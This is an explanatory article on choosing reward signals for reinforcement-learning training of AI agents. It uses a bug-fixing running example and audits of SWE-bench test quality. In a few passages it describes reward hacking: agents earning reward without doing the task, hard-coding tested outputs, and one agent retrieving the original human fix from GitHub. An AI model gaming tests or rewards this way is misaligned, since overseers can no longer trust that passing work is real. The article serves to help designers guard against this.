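# Choosing a reward signal for training AI agents: sparse, dense, intrinsic, model-graded and execution-checked rewards compared

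## What a reward signal does when an agent is trained

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical score (the reward) for the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of language models first applied the method at scale to single replies, using a second model trained on people's preferences to score them. They now also apply it to agents, which browse websites, call tools or edit code over many turns before anyone can tell whether the job got done. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of that shift, puts the length of an agent's attempt at 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering set-up in which the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

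Anyone who trains an agent with rewards has to choose what to reward. The literature describes five kinds of reward: sparse rewards, given once, at the end of an attempt; dense rewards, given for partial progress; intrinsic rewards, given for novelty; model-graded rewards, scored by a language model; and execution-checked rewards, determined by running code. A single reward can be of more than one kind.

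### The training loop

In an agentic environment, a model acts over many turns. At each turn, the model receives an observation, such as a screenshot or the output of a command, and writes an action. The environment carries out the action and returns the next observation. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) write a rollout as $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$, where $o_0$ is the task prompt and $a_T$ is the last action.

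An agent's observations rarely show the full state of its environment. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) gives an example from TextWorld, a text-adventure environment. The agent types "go south" and reads that it is now in front of a garden. It can't see the full state of the game, so it has to act on the history of what it has seen and done. The policy is the rule that uses this history to give each possible next action a probability. In a language agent, the policy is the model itself.

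The running example is a bug-fixing task. An agent receives a code repository and a description of a bug in it, and has 40 turns to search, open and edit files and run commands. The fix counts only if it passes all of ten tests that the agent never sees. Before training, the agent succeeds in 5% of its rollouts, which is its base success rate (p). This figure is realistic for a small model. Wang and Ammanabrolu report 4% for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on programming tasks from the SWE-Gym collection with up to 40 tool calls.

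*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a loop of three steps. Worker processes collect rollouts, an evaluator turns the rollouts into rewards, and a learner updates the model and passes the new version back to the workers. In *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, training a web-browsing agent on about 2,200 tasks involved roughly 54,000 rollouts over 90 rounds. A mistake in the reward harms both the current update and the data for later ones, because the updated model produces the next batch of rollouts.

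### From reward to update

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given turn to the end of the rollout. The general definition multiplies each later reward by a discount factor γ once per step, so distant rewards count for less. With γ at 0.95 per turn, a reward of 1 for success on turn 40 would add only about 0.14 to the return from turn 1. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1. With that setting, if the only reward comes at the end, every turn's return equals that final reward.

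A policy-gradient method uses these returns to change the model. For each action in a rollout, the learner works out which small change in the model's parameters would make that action more probable, given the history before it. It multiplies that change by the action's advantage, meaning how much better the rollout or step did than a baseline. Then it adds up the results over the batch and takes a small step. In symbols the step follows

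$$\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the history at turn $t$, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $A_t$ the advantage. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less so. The text that the environment produced drops out of the sum, since the agent did not choose it.

In this calculation, the reward is only a number that scales the update to each action's probability. The learner never has to differentiate the reward, so it can come from a test suite or another model's judgment. The update acts directly only on actions the agent tried, so a large reward for a perfect fix has no direct effect if no rollout contains one.

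Methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each point in the rollout. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no critic: it runs the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. If rollout $i$ earned the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

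$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

with the mean and the standard deviation computed over the group.

Suppose the bug-fixing agent makes four attempts and one passes all ten tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If two of the four had passed, the advantages would be +1 and −1. If a share $q$ of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, so rarer successes get larger advantages. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

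A reward of 100 for a success instead of 1 would change none of these figures, because the mean and the standard deviation grow in proportion. Under GRPO, the advantages depend on how the rewards in a group are spaced relative to one another. Partial credit changes that spacing. Suppose the reward is the share of hidden tests that pass, and the four rollouts pass ten, seven, three and none of the ten tests. Their advantages are about +1.31, +0.53, −0.53 and −1.31. The second rollout's actions become more probable even though it did not fix the bug. Whether that is desirable depends on whether a patch that passes seven tests is a step towards one that passes all ten.

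In the multi-turn version of GRPO that Yang, Wu and colleagues use, all turns of a rollout share one advantage. The method therefore does not do credit assignment, that is, work out which steps caused the result. In Zhang's example, a rollout has one wrong tool call at turn 3 and dozens of correct calls after it, and all of them receive the same penalty. Some evidence suggests that single turns do change an agent's prospects. Ren and colleagues trained a critic alongside a search agent and measured how much its predictions of the final reward varied within each rollout. Differences between turns made up a median of 89.5% of that variation, and differences between tokens within a turn made up the rest. However, the data come from a single training run, and a critic's predictions do not prove what caused the result.

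A reward that scores steps separately lets the learner distinguish between them. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant of GRPO that uses a process reward model, a model trained to score single steps, to rate every step of every attempt. The learner normalizes these ratings over the whole group. The advantage at any point is the sum of the normalized ratings from the current step to the end, so each step is credited or blamed for the steps after it but not for those before it.

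### When the reward arrives, and who computes it

Sparse and dense describe when the reward arrives. A sparse reward comes once, at the end, while a dense reward also comes for progress along the way. Intrinsic, model-graded and execution-checked describe who or what computes the reward. Zhang, Jia and colleagues make much the same distinction between the scoring mechanism, which is a learned evaluator or a program, and how its output is assigned to whole responses or single steps. Wang and Ammanabrolu distinguish the reward's source from its granularity.

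Rewards from executed code can be sparse or dense. *SWE-Master* (2026), on training software-engineering agents, gives a reward of 1 if the agent's patch passes both the tests that failed before the fix and the tests that already passed, and 0 otherwise. *SWE-MILE* (2026) also runs both kinds of test, but it gives milestone rewards based on how many pass as the rollout goes on and which relevant files the agent has found and inspected. A reward based on the share of tests passed at the end falls between the two. It arrives as late as a sparse reward, but Wang and Ammanabrolu class it as dense because it reflects partial completion.

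A model grader, a language model that scores a result or a step, has the same freedom. Yang, Wu and colleagues give their grader the instruction, the history of the web session, recent screenshots and the final answer, and ask only whether the task succeeded. Other developers use a language model to judge individual steps. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) traces this work to the complaint that a single final reward cannot distinguish useful actions from redundant or mistaken ones.

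Novelty bonuses can also be computed per sequence or per token. The survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues describes i-MENTOR, which computes one bonus for a whole reasoning sequence based on a predictor network's error. CD-RLHF applies a similar prediction error to each token.

| Who computes the reward | Sparse: once, at the end | Dense: partial progress or single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Executed code (execution-checked) | *SWE-Master*: 1 if the patch passes all tests, otherwise 0 | *SWE-MILE*: milestones based on passing tests and relevant files found |
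| A model (model-graded) | Yang, Wu and colleagues: a grader judges the finished web session | *Lean4AgenticRL*, on earlier work: a language model judges individual steps |
| A novelty measure (intrinsic) | i-MENTOR, in the survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues: one bonus for the whole attempt | CD-RLHF, in the same survey: a bonus for single tokens |

A reward can therefore be both sparse and execution-checked, as the *SWE-Master* reward is. The designer chooses a row and a column, and can also combine rewards from different cells. Unlike the other rows, the bottom row contains no information about the task. For the bug-fixing agent, a novelty bonus might go to any rollout that opens a file few earlier rollouts have opened, whether or not the bug is in it. Designers usually add such a bonus to a task reward for this reason, rather than using it alone.

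The rows overlap. Wang and Ammanabrolu had two language models write test suites for the agent's code and computed a reward from those suites. The tests were run, but they were a model's guess at what correct behaviour looks like, so the two researchers sensibly class the reward as model-based. Yang, Wu and colleagues combine sources differently, giving a web session a positive reward only if the grader passes it and a program confirms that the agent's output followed the required format.

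### Three criteria for judging a reward

The first criterion is how well the reward agrees with real task completion. To measure this, a designer has people or a more trustworthy check determine which rollouts in a sample succeeded, then counts false passes (rewards given to failed attempts) and false fails (rewards withheld from successful ones). A single accuracy figure can be misleading when success is rare. Suppose a grader for the bug-fixing agent recognizes every real fix and wrongly passes 5% of the failures, which makes it right about 95% of the time. If 5 of 100 rollouts are real fixes, nearly 5 more are false passes, so almost half of the rewards go to patches that do not work.

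The reference a grader is compared with matters as much as how often the two agree. Yang, Wu and colleagues report that a small grader they trained agreed with GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model, on 89.8% of 500 rollouts. This measures how well the grader imitates GPT-4.1, but is weaker evidence of how often either model recognizes a completed task. Human labels also contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* reports that around 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a carefully labelled set of reasoning steps, are wrong. Agreement can also fall during training if the agent learns to earn the reward without doing the task (reward hacking), so checking only a sample drawn before training is not enough.

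The second criterion is learnability, which is whether the agent can improve from this reward, over this many turns, from where it starts. The direct measure is the success rate on held-out tasks during training. A measure that takes less compute and is available before training is the share of informative groups, meaning groups whose rewards differ. GRPO can learn only from these groups, so their share indicates how much of the collected experience will have any effect. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a study of model graders, measures the share of groups in which all rewards are equal and, for finer detail, the share of tied pairs within a group. If six of eight responses score 0.8 and the other two score 0.6 and 0, the group is informative, but 15 of its 28 pairs (53.6%) are tied.

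A reward needs high scores on these statistics for an agent to learn from it, but high scores are far from enough. If the reward were a random number drawn for each rollout, practically every group would count as informative, yet the agent would learn nothing. Learnability also depends on the training algorithm. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one set of TextWorld tasks, where it initially succeeded 28% of the time. PPO raised its success rate to 72%, while GRPO raised it only to 36%. A reward that looks unlearnable under one algorithm may therefore be worth trying with another.

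The third criterion, cost, covers both building the reward and computing it for every rollout. Running costs are easy to express in money or machine time per rollout. Yang, Wu and colleagues needed 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 for a typical training run and paid about 545 US dollars, a little over one cent per call. Building costs are harder to estimate because they are mostly people's time spent writing tests, labelling rollouts and deciding what counts as progress. Yang, Jiang and colleagues consider this the main drawback of dense rewards, since accurate step-level scores require domain expertise and careful annotation, whereas a sparse reward needs only a definition of success.

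## Checking success by running code: execution-based rewards

An execution check is a program that runs the agent's output, or inspects what the agent left behind, and returns a verdict. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), notes that the field widely regards such checks as the most reliable reward for repairing software. The verdict does not depend on anyone's opinion during training, but someone has to write the tests beforehand, and every mistake in them becomes a mistake in the reward.

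### Building a check for a code repository

The designer first states what must be true at the end of the rollout, in terms that a program can check. In the running example, the bug must be gone and everything that worked before must still work. Each requirement needs its own tests.

To check a bug fix, the designer writes tests that fail on the original code and pass once the bug is gone, then adds regression tests, which pass both before and after the fix. A patch has to pass both sets to earn the reward, as in *SWE-Master*. Without the regression tests, an agent could earn the reward for fixing a crashing function by making the function do nothing.

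Large training collections take these tests from the history of open-source projects. A developer who fixes a bug on GitHub, a site that hosts code, usually submits a pull request, which is a proposed change that links to the issue (the bug report) and often includes new tests. The Qwen Team's pipeline separates the fix from the tests and restores the repository to its state before the fix. It then packs everything into a container, an isolated copy of the software environment, with a script that returns pass or fail. The script must fail when only the new tests are in place and pass when the fix is added. If either check goes wrong, an agent keeps repairing the script.

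Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this validation shows that an agent can earn the reward, but not that every correct fix will earn it or that incorrect fixes won't.

The tests must stay hidden from the agent, because otherwise it could write code that only returns the expected values for the tested inputs. The designer must also hide the solution. A repository's history may contain the later commit (saved change) that fixed the bug, so the Qwen Team deletes every commit made after the pull request. It also cuts off network access for tasks that do not need it, which matters for public projects. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), a small study by an organization that evaluates AI systems, an agent found the original human fix on GitHub in several runs, and METR had to exclude those runs.

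Every rollout has to start from a fresh copy of the same environment. If files or running processes survive from one rollout to the next, the second rollout's reward depends partly on what the first one did.

### Checking the final state of an application

Many agents change records in an application rather than produce a patch. The same two requirements apply, but the tests inspect the application's final state. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications with about 100 simulated users. The agent operates the applications by writing and running Python code over dozens of turns. Hidden tests then check the state of the applications, and the task counts as done only if every test passes.

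Suppose an agent has to cancel one customer's order in a shop's database. One test checks that the order's status is "cancelled". A second test serves as a regression test by comparing the rest of the database with a snapshot from before the rollout, and fails if any other record has changed. This second test needs a list of permitted changes, such as new entries in an activity log, or it will fail agents that completed the task correctly.

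A final-state check accepts any route to the required state, so the agent does not have to follow a reference solution. It cannot measure success on tasks that leave the state unchanged, such as answering a question about last month's orders. For those tasks, the designer has to compare the agent's answer with a stored one.

### Separating infrastructure faults from failures

A rollout can end without a verdict, for instance because its host machine crashes. Scoring such a rollout 0 may punish good work. Pu and colleagues therefore distinguish faults by their cause. An agent that writes an infinite loop or exhausts its own memory has failed and gets 0. If the server software reports that the fault was on its side, for example because a neighbouring rollout used up the shared memory, they remove the rollout from the group before computing advantages.

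The order of these steps matters. Suppose that one of the bug-fixing agent's four attempts passes, two fail, and one crashes through no fault of the agent. If the crash counts as a failure, the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, even though the agent may have acted well in the crashed one. If the designer removes the crashed attempt before computing advantages, the successful attempt gets +1.41 and the two failed attempts get −0.71 each.

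Before Pu and colleagues stabilized their servers, similar training runs levelled off at solving around 47% of AppWorld tasks. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73 to 74%. Pu and colleagues cannot separate the effect of fewer incorrect zero rewards from that of fewer lost rollouts, and they did not log how many rollouts the rule removed. The rule is also a heuristic, because an agent that runs arbitrary code can itself cause almost any server fault.

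For software repair, the same researchers used a different rule for rollouts that produced nothing to test. A rollout that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch received −0.2, while a patch that failed its tests received 0.

### False passes and false fails

Even when everything runs properly, tests can pass a wrong patch (a false pass) or fail a correct one (a false fail). Zhang, Xu and colleagues give an example of each from SWE-Gym. In a task from the data library pandas, a patch passed every original test although it ignored one of the function's arguments. In a task from the data-management tool DVC, a test relied on a private method and a private flag that the issue never names, so a patch could fix the reported problem correctly without them and still fail.

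Let $a$ be the probability that a failed attempt gets the reward anyway, and $b$ the probability that a successful attempt does not. A share $p$ of the rollouts really succeeds, and a share $1-b$ of those earns the reward. The remaining $1-p$ really fail, and a share $a$ of those earns it too. With a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward is therefore

$$E[R] = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

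For the bug-fixing agent, take p = 5%, a = 5% and b = 0, the rates of the imperfect grader described earlier. The expected reward is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0975, almost twice the true success rate, and only about 51% of the rewarded rollouts are real successes. The share changes quickly with p:

| True success rate (p) | Mean reward, a = 5%, b = 0 | Real successes among rewarded rollouts | Mean reward, a = 5%, b = 30% | Real successes among rewarded rollouts |
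|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0% | 17% | 5.7% | 12% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 51% | 8.3% | 42% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 83% | 18.0% | 78% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 95% | 37.5% | 93% |

A false-pass rate that hardly matters for a competent agent can account for most of the rewards a weak agent earns. If all eight attempts in a group are wrong, a 5% false-pass rate gives a 34% chance that at least one earns a reward. GRPO then makes that wrong attempt more likely.

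The factor $1-a-b$ measures how much the reward responds to real improvement. If a and b are both 20%, a rise of 10 percentage points in the true success rate raises the expected reward by only 6 points. If they add up to 1, the reward carries no information about success. In a 2026 analysis summarized by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Rad and colleagues found that when errors are random, this factor determines whether GRPO learns.

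A designer who knew a and b could recover the true success rate by subtracting a from the mean reward and dividing by $1-a-b$. But applying this correction to each reward would not change a GRPO update, because normalization within the group removes any fixed shift or rescaling. Reducing the errors themselves is better.

The mean reward before training also puts a rough ceiling on a. Wang and Ammanabrolu report that their untrained 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.7% on the SWE-Gym tasks with the largest test suites (more than 53 tests). So the false-pass rate on those tasks can't be as high as 5%, at least until training changes what the agent tries.

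### How often tests are wrong

The best-known audits concern SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Its original tests had known faults. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, with three reviewers for each, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

That screening missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct fix need not share. For example, one test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear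 in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that the description did not mention. One task described a single defect in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be faulty.

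OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. Investigator agents examined these, and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, with five engineers per task, 249 were found to be broken (34.1%). Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so any faults there went uncounted.

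Both audits are better at finding false fails than false passes. The first selected problems by how often a model failed them, and a problem with lax tests rarely looks hard. Reviewers of SWE-bench Pro did find tests that let incomplete fixes pass, but they disagreed about how common these were. Such tests were the most frequent complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

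To measure false passes, someone has to examine the patches that passed. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by AI agents and to say whether they would merge each one (accept it into the project), without telling them who had written it. As a baseline, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, about half of the agents' test-passing patches would not have been merged, and merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automated test scores.

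Some of the rejected patches did not resolve the issue or broke other code, and those are false passes under any definition. Others worked but fell short of the project's standards for style and clarity. These are false passes only if the designer wanted a change that the project could use as it stands, rather than just a fixed bug. METR also stresses that the agents had a single attempt, whereas human contributors can revise a patch after feedback.

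METR also looked for false fails and found that the tests had rejected valid patches for 1 of 27 issues. This rate is far below OpenAI's, but METR's sample came from a pilot and a secondary check, while OpenAI examined issues that models kept failing.

### From benchmarks to training data

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are evaluation benchmarks, so their error rates do not transfer directly to training sets, but the same causes of error apply to both. Collections such as SWE-Gym also take issues and tests from pull requests and admit tasks by the same before-and-after validation, usually without the expert review that SWE-bench Verified received. Developers wrote those tests to confirm one particular change and had no reason to make them accept every other correct fix.

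Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured how often SWE-Gym's tests reject correct fixes. Two families of language models, Claude and GPT, compared every assertion (a single condition within a test) with the issue. When either family flagged an assertion as likely to reject a correct fix, it had to write such a fix and show that the tests rejected it. This process found at least one such test in 55% of the 2,001 tasks. The true figure may be lower, because language models also judged whether the alternative fixes were reasonable. When two of the researchers examined 45 flagged assertions without knowing the models' verdicts, they agreed with the models on 33.

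These faults are most common in the tasks that look hardest. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of those that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The Qwen Team, using a different model and task collection, also found far more low-quality tasks among those its agent never solved. A measured success rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that a task is too hard. The quickest way to tell whether the test is at fault is to read the failing assertion and check whether the issue or the repository contains the information needed to satisfy it.

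If the task description leaves out the information, the designer can add it without changing the test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues repaired 184 tasks this way, out of 588 attempts. On the repaired tasks, the model passed an average of 2.1 more times out of eight. On one task, it went from zero passes to seven after a single sentence was added.

False passes were common too. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed on the audited tasks, 26.1% were wrong by a strict standard that required both model families to reject the patch and a script to demonstrate the broken behaviour. Another 37.3% remained undetermined. False passes made up between 19% and 36% of passing patches at every difficulty level.

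This share differs from a, which is a share of the failed attempts. On tasks where one attempt in eight passed, it corresponds to an a of about 3 to 5%, assuming that the undetermined patches were correct and that no correct patch failed. The 5% in the running example is therefore realistic for a hard task. On easier tasks, the same share of false passes implies a much higher a, because the false passes come from fewer failed attempts.

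### What faulty tests do to training

The formula for expected reward treats errors as random, with the same a and b for every rollout. Real tests make the same mistake whenever they check the same kind of solution, so an agent can learn the mistake. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added such systematic errors to the check for a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, learning slowed down, stalled below its potential or collapsed. Neither the overall error rate nor the gap $1-a-b$ reliably predicted the outcome. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' summary of the pattern, false fails mainly delay learning, while false passes can stall or destroy it. The task was artificial and the researchers chose the errors by hand, so the result shows that these failures are possible but gives little evidence of how common they are.

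For coding agents, the most direct evidence comes from training runs by Zhang, Xu and colleagues after their audit. They used GRPO to train the same 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited ones. The two sets had a similar mix of difficulty, and each was used for three runs. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 percentage points higher on held-out problems from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

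The gains are modest, and on each benchmark taken alone, scores from individual runs on the original and audited tasks overlap, but results during training support the gains. On a separate set of 100 development problems, the two groups stayed close for the first 40 of 80 steps, so a short trial run could have missed the later difference. The models trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% by step 30 and fell to 48.0% by the end, while those trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%.

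Many developers drop tasks that the agent never solves, but doing this instead of an audit gave no overall gain in these experiments. GRPO learns only from informative groups, so a faulty test that every attempt fails only wastes compute. Never-solved faulty tasks supplied 11.1% of the groups in the original set but only 0.9% of the informative ones. The damage comes from faulty tasks that the agent sometimes passes, which supplied 19.5% of the informative groups. Dropping never-solved tasks leaves all of these in the training set.

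In one task, the agent has to add a warning to pandas. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the hidden test passes only if the warning matches the project's exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four others failed only because their wording differed. The update therefore rewarded guessing or remembering the sentence. In another task, a test also required a second feature that the issue never mentions. Of 40 attempts, 30 implemented what the issue described but received no reward, and the only rewarded attempt had also added the second feature.

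Adding tests to catch false passes achieved less. The researchers wrote 493 new tests for 143 of the tasks, which caught about a quarter of the false passes. In the two runs with the necessary records, models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than models that had never trained on them. Benchmark scores did not change detectably, but the benchmarks also accept false passes, so they could not have shown whether the models had learned to write fewer wrong patches. Arctic-SWE, another 2026 project, reported a gain from stronger tests, using 4,889 tasks whose tests it had found too loose, but the result came from single runs.

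The Qwen Team tried a lighter method. An agent powered by a language model reads each task, explores the repository and judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved an internal model's results on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but its results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same. In the filter's best configuration, 76% of its positive verdicts on whether tests and instruction matched agreed with human labels, and it found 87% of the cases that people had marked positive. A single pass may still be good enough for many purposes. In the SWE-Gym audit, a rating by one model family, without running any code, agreed with the final verdict on 91 to 95% of tasks. No one has yet tested whether such a pass is enough to improve training.

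Checks in mathematics have a related weakness. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rule-based answer checkers often reject correct answers because they accept too few equivalent forms. It keeps the fast rules as the main reward but has a small language model recheck rejected answers, and it also uses the model's decisions to estimate the false-fail rate. The same design could suit coding agents, since the second check runs only on failures, but it would not catch false passes.

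In a test of such a remedy, an improvement over the untrained model does not prove that the reward is correct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random rewards raised the mathematics scores of some models. Comparing two rewards on the same held-out tasks, with equal amounts of training, is far more informative.

### What tests leave out

Tests cover only what someone thought to check, and some qualities are hard to check by running code. In a 2025 study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released that year, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions in detail, including four that had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation,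 three broke formatting or typing rules, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four usable. Four submissions are too few for reliable percentages, but they show that code can pass all the developers' tests and still need work before it can be merged.

Designers can close some of these gaps with more code, for example by adding the results of existing format and type checkers to the reward. Side effects are harder to catch, because regression tests only protect behaviour that someone has already written tests for. Readability and good documentation have no obvious test.

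Intent is harder still because, as the Qwen Team points out, the purpose of a change may depend on private discussions, project conventions or a maintainer's expectations that the issue may not mention. Some tests in the team's collection even required a typo because the original developer had made one.

For other tasks, code cannot check the whole result. A program can confirm that a web page loads and that its buttons respond, but not that the layout is clear. A specification for a large software project leaves most design decisions open, so no test suite written in advance can cover every acceptable version. Open-ended research poses the same problem. Pu and colleagues therefore limit their claims to environments where code can determine success. They do not extend them to browser control, where their method would need a verifier that may not exist.

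## Grading success with a language model when no check can be run

Suppose the bug-fixing agent must also write an explanation of what went wrong for the person who reported the bug. No program can tell whether the explanation is clear and correct. For tasks like this, designers usually have a model grader judge the finished work. A grader needs only written instructions, so it is quick to set up. But its verdict on the same work can change from one run to the next, and an agent can learn to produce whatever the grader tends to pass.

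### Forms of grading

A grader can give each result a single score, either pass/fail or a number on a scale. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such a grader as a baseline, with each answer rated from 1 to 10 and the rating rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Coarse scales produce many ties. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had a model score pairs of attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. An ordinary grader gave both attempts the same score in about 27% of comparisons. Their alternative averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each. If the grader puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 5, the ordinary method records 4, while theirs records 4.4. This removed the ties, but some of the new rankings were wrong. On one pair of attempts, the ordinary grader tied in 88 of 100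 runs and picked the correct attempt in the other 12. With averaged scores on a 20-point scale, it picked the correct attempt 77 times and the failed one 23 times. In GRPO training, a wrong ranking favours the worse attempt, whereas a tie favours neither.

In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two attempts at the same task side by side. Kwok and colleagues turn the difference between the two scores into the probability that attempt $i$ is better than attempt $j$,

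$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i - R_j)}},$$

and rank each attempt by its average over all its comparisons. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 takes 120 comparisons. Their shortcut arranges the attempts in a random ring, compares each one with its two neighbours, and then compares all of them only with the leaders. With two leaders, this takes 45 comparisons. Each attempt appears in the ring once in first position and once in second, which offsets any tendency of the grader to favour one position. Pairwise grading only ranks the attempts, though. If all 16 fail, the best of the failures still gets the highest reward.

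The designer can also give the grader a reference answer and ask whether the agent's result agrees with it. This helps when a correct answer can take many forms. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a web task whose programmed check accepted only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so it rejected a full sentence naming that park. A model grader can recognize that the two answers agree.

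When an agent works in an application, the designer can log the application's final state, for example as a screenshot, a text version of the page or a list of changed records. The grader then has evidence of what the agent did and doesn't have to rely on the agent's own account.

### Turning a rubric into a number

A rubric breaks "good" down into separate criteria, each with a weight. The grader decides whether the result meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the result earns:

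$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the result meets it and 0 otherwise.

One medical question from Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table shows the rubric applied to two invented answers, using the researchers' training weights. Answer A calculates 780 mEq correctly and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but leaves out the calculation and the patient's data.

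| Criterion | Weight | Answer A (unsafe dose) | Answer B (safe dose) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | half met | not met |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | met | not met |
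| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Does not ignore the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | not met | met |
| **Reward (out of a total weight of 5.3)** | | **0.38 or 0.51** | **0.49** |

The fourth criterion has two parts, and answer A meets only one of them. A strict grader gives A no credit for that criterion, so A scores 2.0/5.3, or 0.38, and loses to B. A lenient grader gives full credit, so A scores 2.7/5.3, or 0.51, and beats B by 0.02. If these two answers were the whole group, GRPO would turn that 0.02 lead into advantages of +1 for A, the unsafe answer, and −1 for B, the safe one.

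Splitting the fourth criterion in two would remove the ambiguity, but in a weighted sum, points from other criteria could still offset a dangerous mistake. If some mistakes are disqualifying, the designer can set the whole reward to 0 whenever an answer contains one.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This version performed best overall in their experiments, but it is harder to inspect because no one can see which criterion lowered an answer's score.

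### Validating a grader against human labels

Precision and recall summarize how a grader's verdicts compare with human labels on a sample of rollouts. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that are real successes. Recall is the share of real successes that the grader passes, so the false-fail rate is 1 minus recall.

Before training an agent to operate Android phones, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, tested how often a model grader agreed with people. Human annotators read the instruction and full history of 296 attempts, 147 in English and 149 in Chinese, and marked each as a success or a failure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the same attempts using nine different combinations of inputs and instructions. When it saw only the final state, it agreed with the annotators on 76% of the English attempts and 80% of the Chinese ones. With every screenshot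 and action, agreement rose to 85% and 87%. The best version for English also marked where on the screen the agent had tapped, and reached 90% agreement, with 93% precision and 90% recall. For Chinese, marks and a written summary of each change gave 89% agreement, with 88% precision and 81% recall.

These figures are probably a little too high, because Beechey and colleagues used the same labels to choose the best of nine versions and to measure its accuracy. Measuring accuracy on a separate set of labelled attempts would have given a fairer estimate.

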